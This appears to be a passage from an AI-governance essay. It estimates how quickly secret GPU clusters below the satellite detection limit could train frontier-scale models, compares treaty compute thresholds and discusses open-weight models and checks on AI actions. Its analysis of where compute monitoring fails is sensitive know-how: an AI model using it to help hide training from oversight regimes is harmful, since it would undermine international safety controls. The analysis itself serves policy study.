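10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

Better training methods shorten the training time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts results from many tests on one scale to compare models that had not taken the same tests. It estimates that better methods make training about six times as efficient each year. After one such year, the cluster could produce an equally capable model in about 48 days.

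The next table applies the same calculation to smaller clusters, assuming that the sixfold gain continues for two years.

| H100-class chips | Approximate power | Time for the model today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7.9 years | 1.3 years | 80 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 13 years | 2.2 years |

Within two years, a cluster well below the satellite detection limit could finish in under three months a job that would take it almost eight years today. Newer chips should make such clusters even easier to hide because they do more calculations per watt.

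These figures are probably optimistic for a secret project. They cover only one successful run, not the failed experiments before it, and they assume the team knows the latest methods, which leading companies try to keep secret. The sixfold rate also may not last. At the threefold rate used in the earlier example of a 16-chip cluster, the time would fall to about 96 days after the first year.

The danger also depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Koopmanschap and Barten list the training limits in several proposed agreements. In about three days, the hidden cluster would pass the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues. It would take nearly eight years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷. A high limit is much easier to enforce with satellites, but judging by recent models, it would probably allow very capable models to be trained.

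Kaplan disclosed in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In raw computing terms, the 10,000-chip cluster could have trained any of those models in under 290 days. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that some used much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which the hidden cluster could reach in 29 days. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a secret team might need considerably more computing to get the same result.

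In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish improvements in training methods, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to use them. If that assumption is wrong, publication would give a hidden project the methods that make a small cluster sufficient. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as the plan's designers had expected.

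Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but perhaps not the strongest. If Claude Fable 5.0 had needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, he reasoned, the hidden cluster would take about 2.4 years to perform them. He also guessed that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient, which would bring the time back to 290 days. The operation count and the efficiency gain are both an outsider's guesses, but if they are roughly right, a strong model may stay out of a hidden cluster's reach for only a year or two.

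### Models that anyone can download

An attacker may not need to train a model, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one with published weights), run it and retrain it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

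Searching for 10 MW buildings would not stop people from running downloaded models, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Omohundro noted in 2024 that a small model from Meta could run on a $90 hobbyist computer. He thought tight controls on GPUs and data centres would make the world safer, but that it was already too late for them. The most capable open models need much better hardware, though a few servers may be enough. An unguarded GPU abroad would run a downloaded model without a proof, and an old gaming card in an adopting state might too.

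Checks on an AI's actions are more reliable than checks on its training. The grid controllers don't need to know who trained an AI, so they can reject a harmful command whether it comes from a downloaded model or a secret laboratory. Omohundro also suggests that drone and robotics companies could refuse to let an AI control their machines unless it has a reliable record of its origin. This would protect people from those companies' drones but not from foreign drones without the restriction.

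When a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of security flaw, defenders of unguarded computers have roughly six to seven months to repair their systems before attackers can download a model with similar abilities. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced cyber incidents, though such polls would not detect an intruder waiting inside a power company's network.
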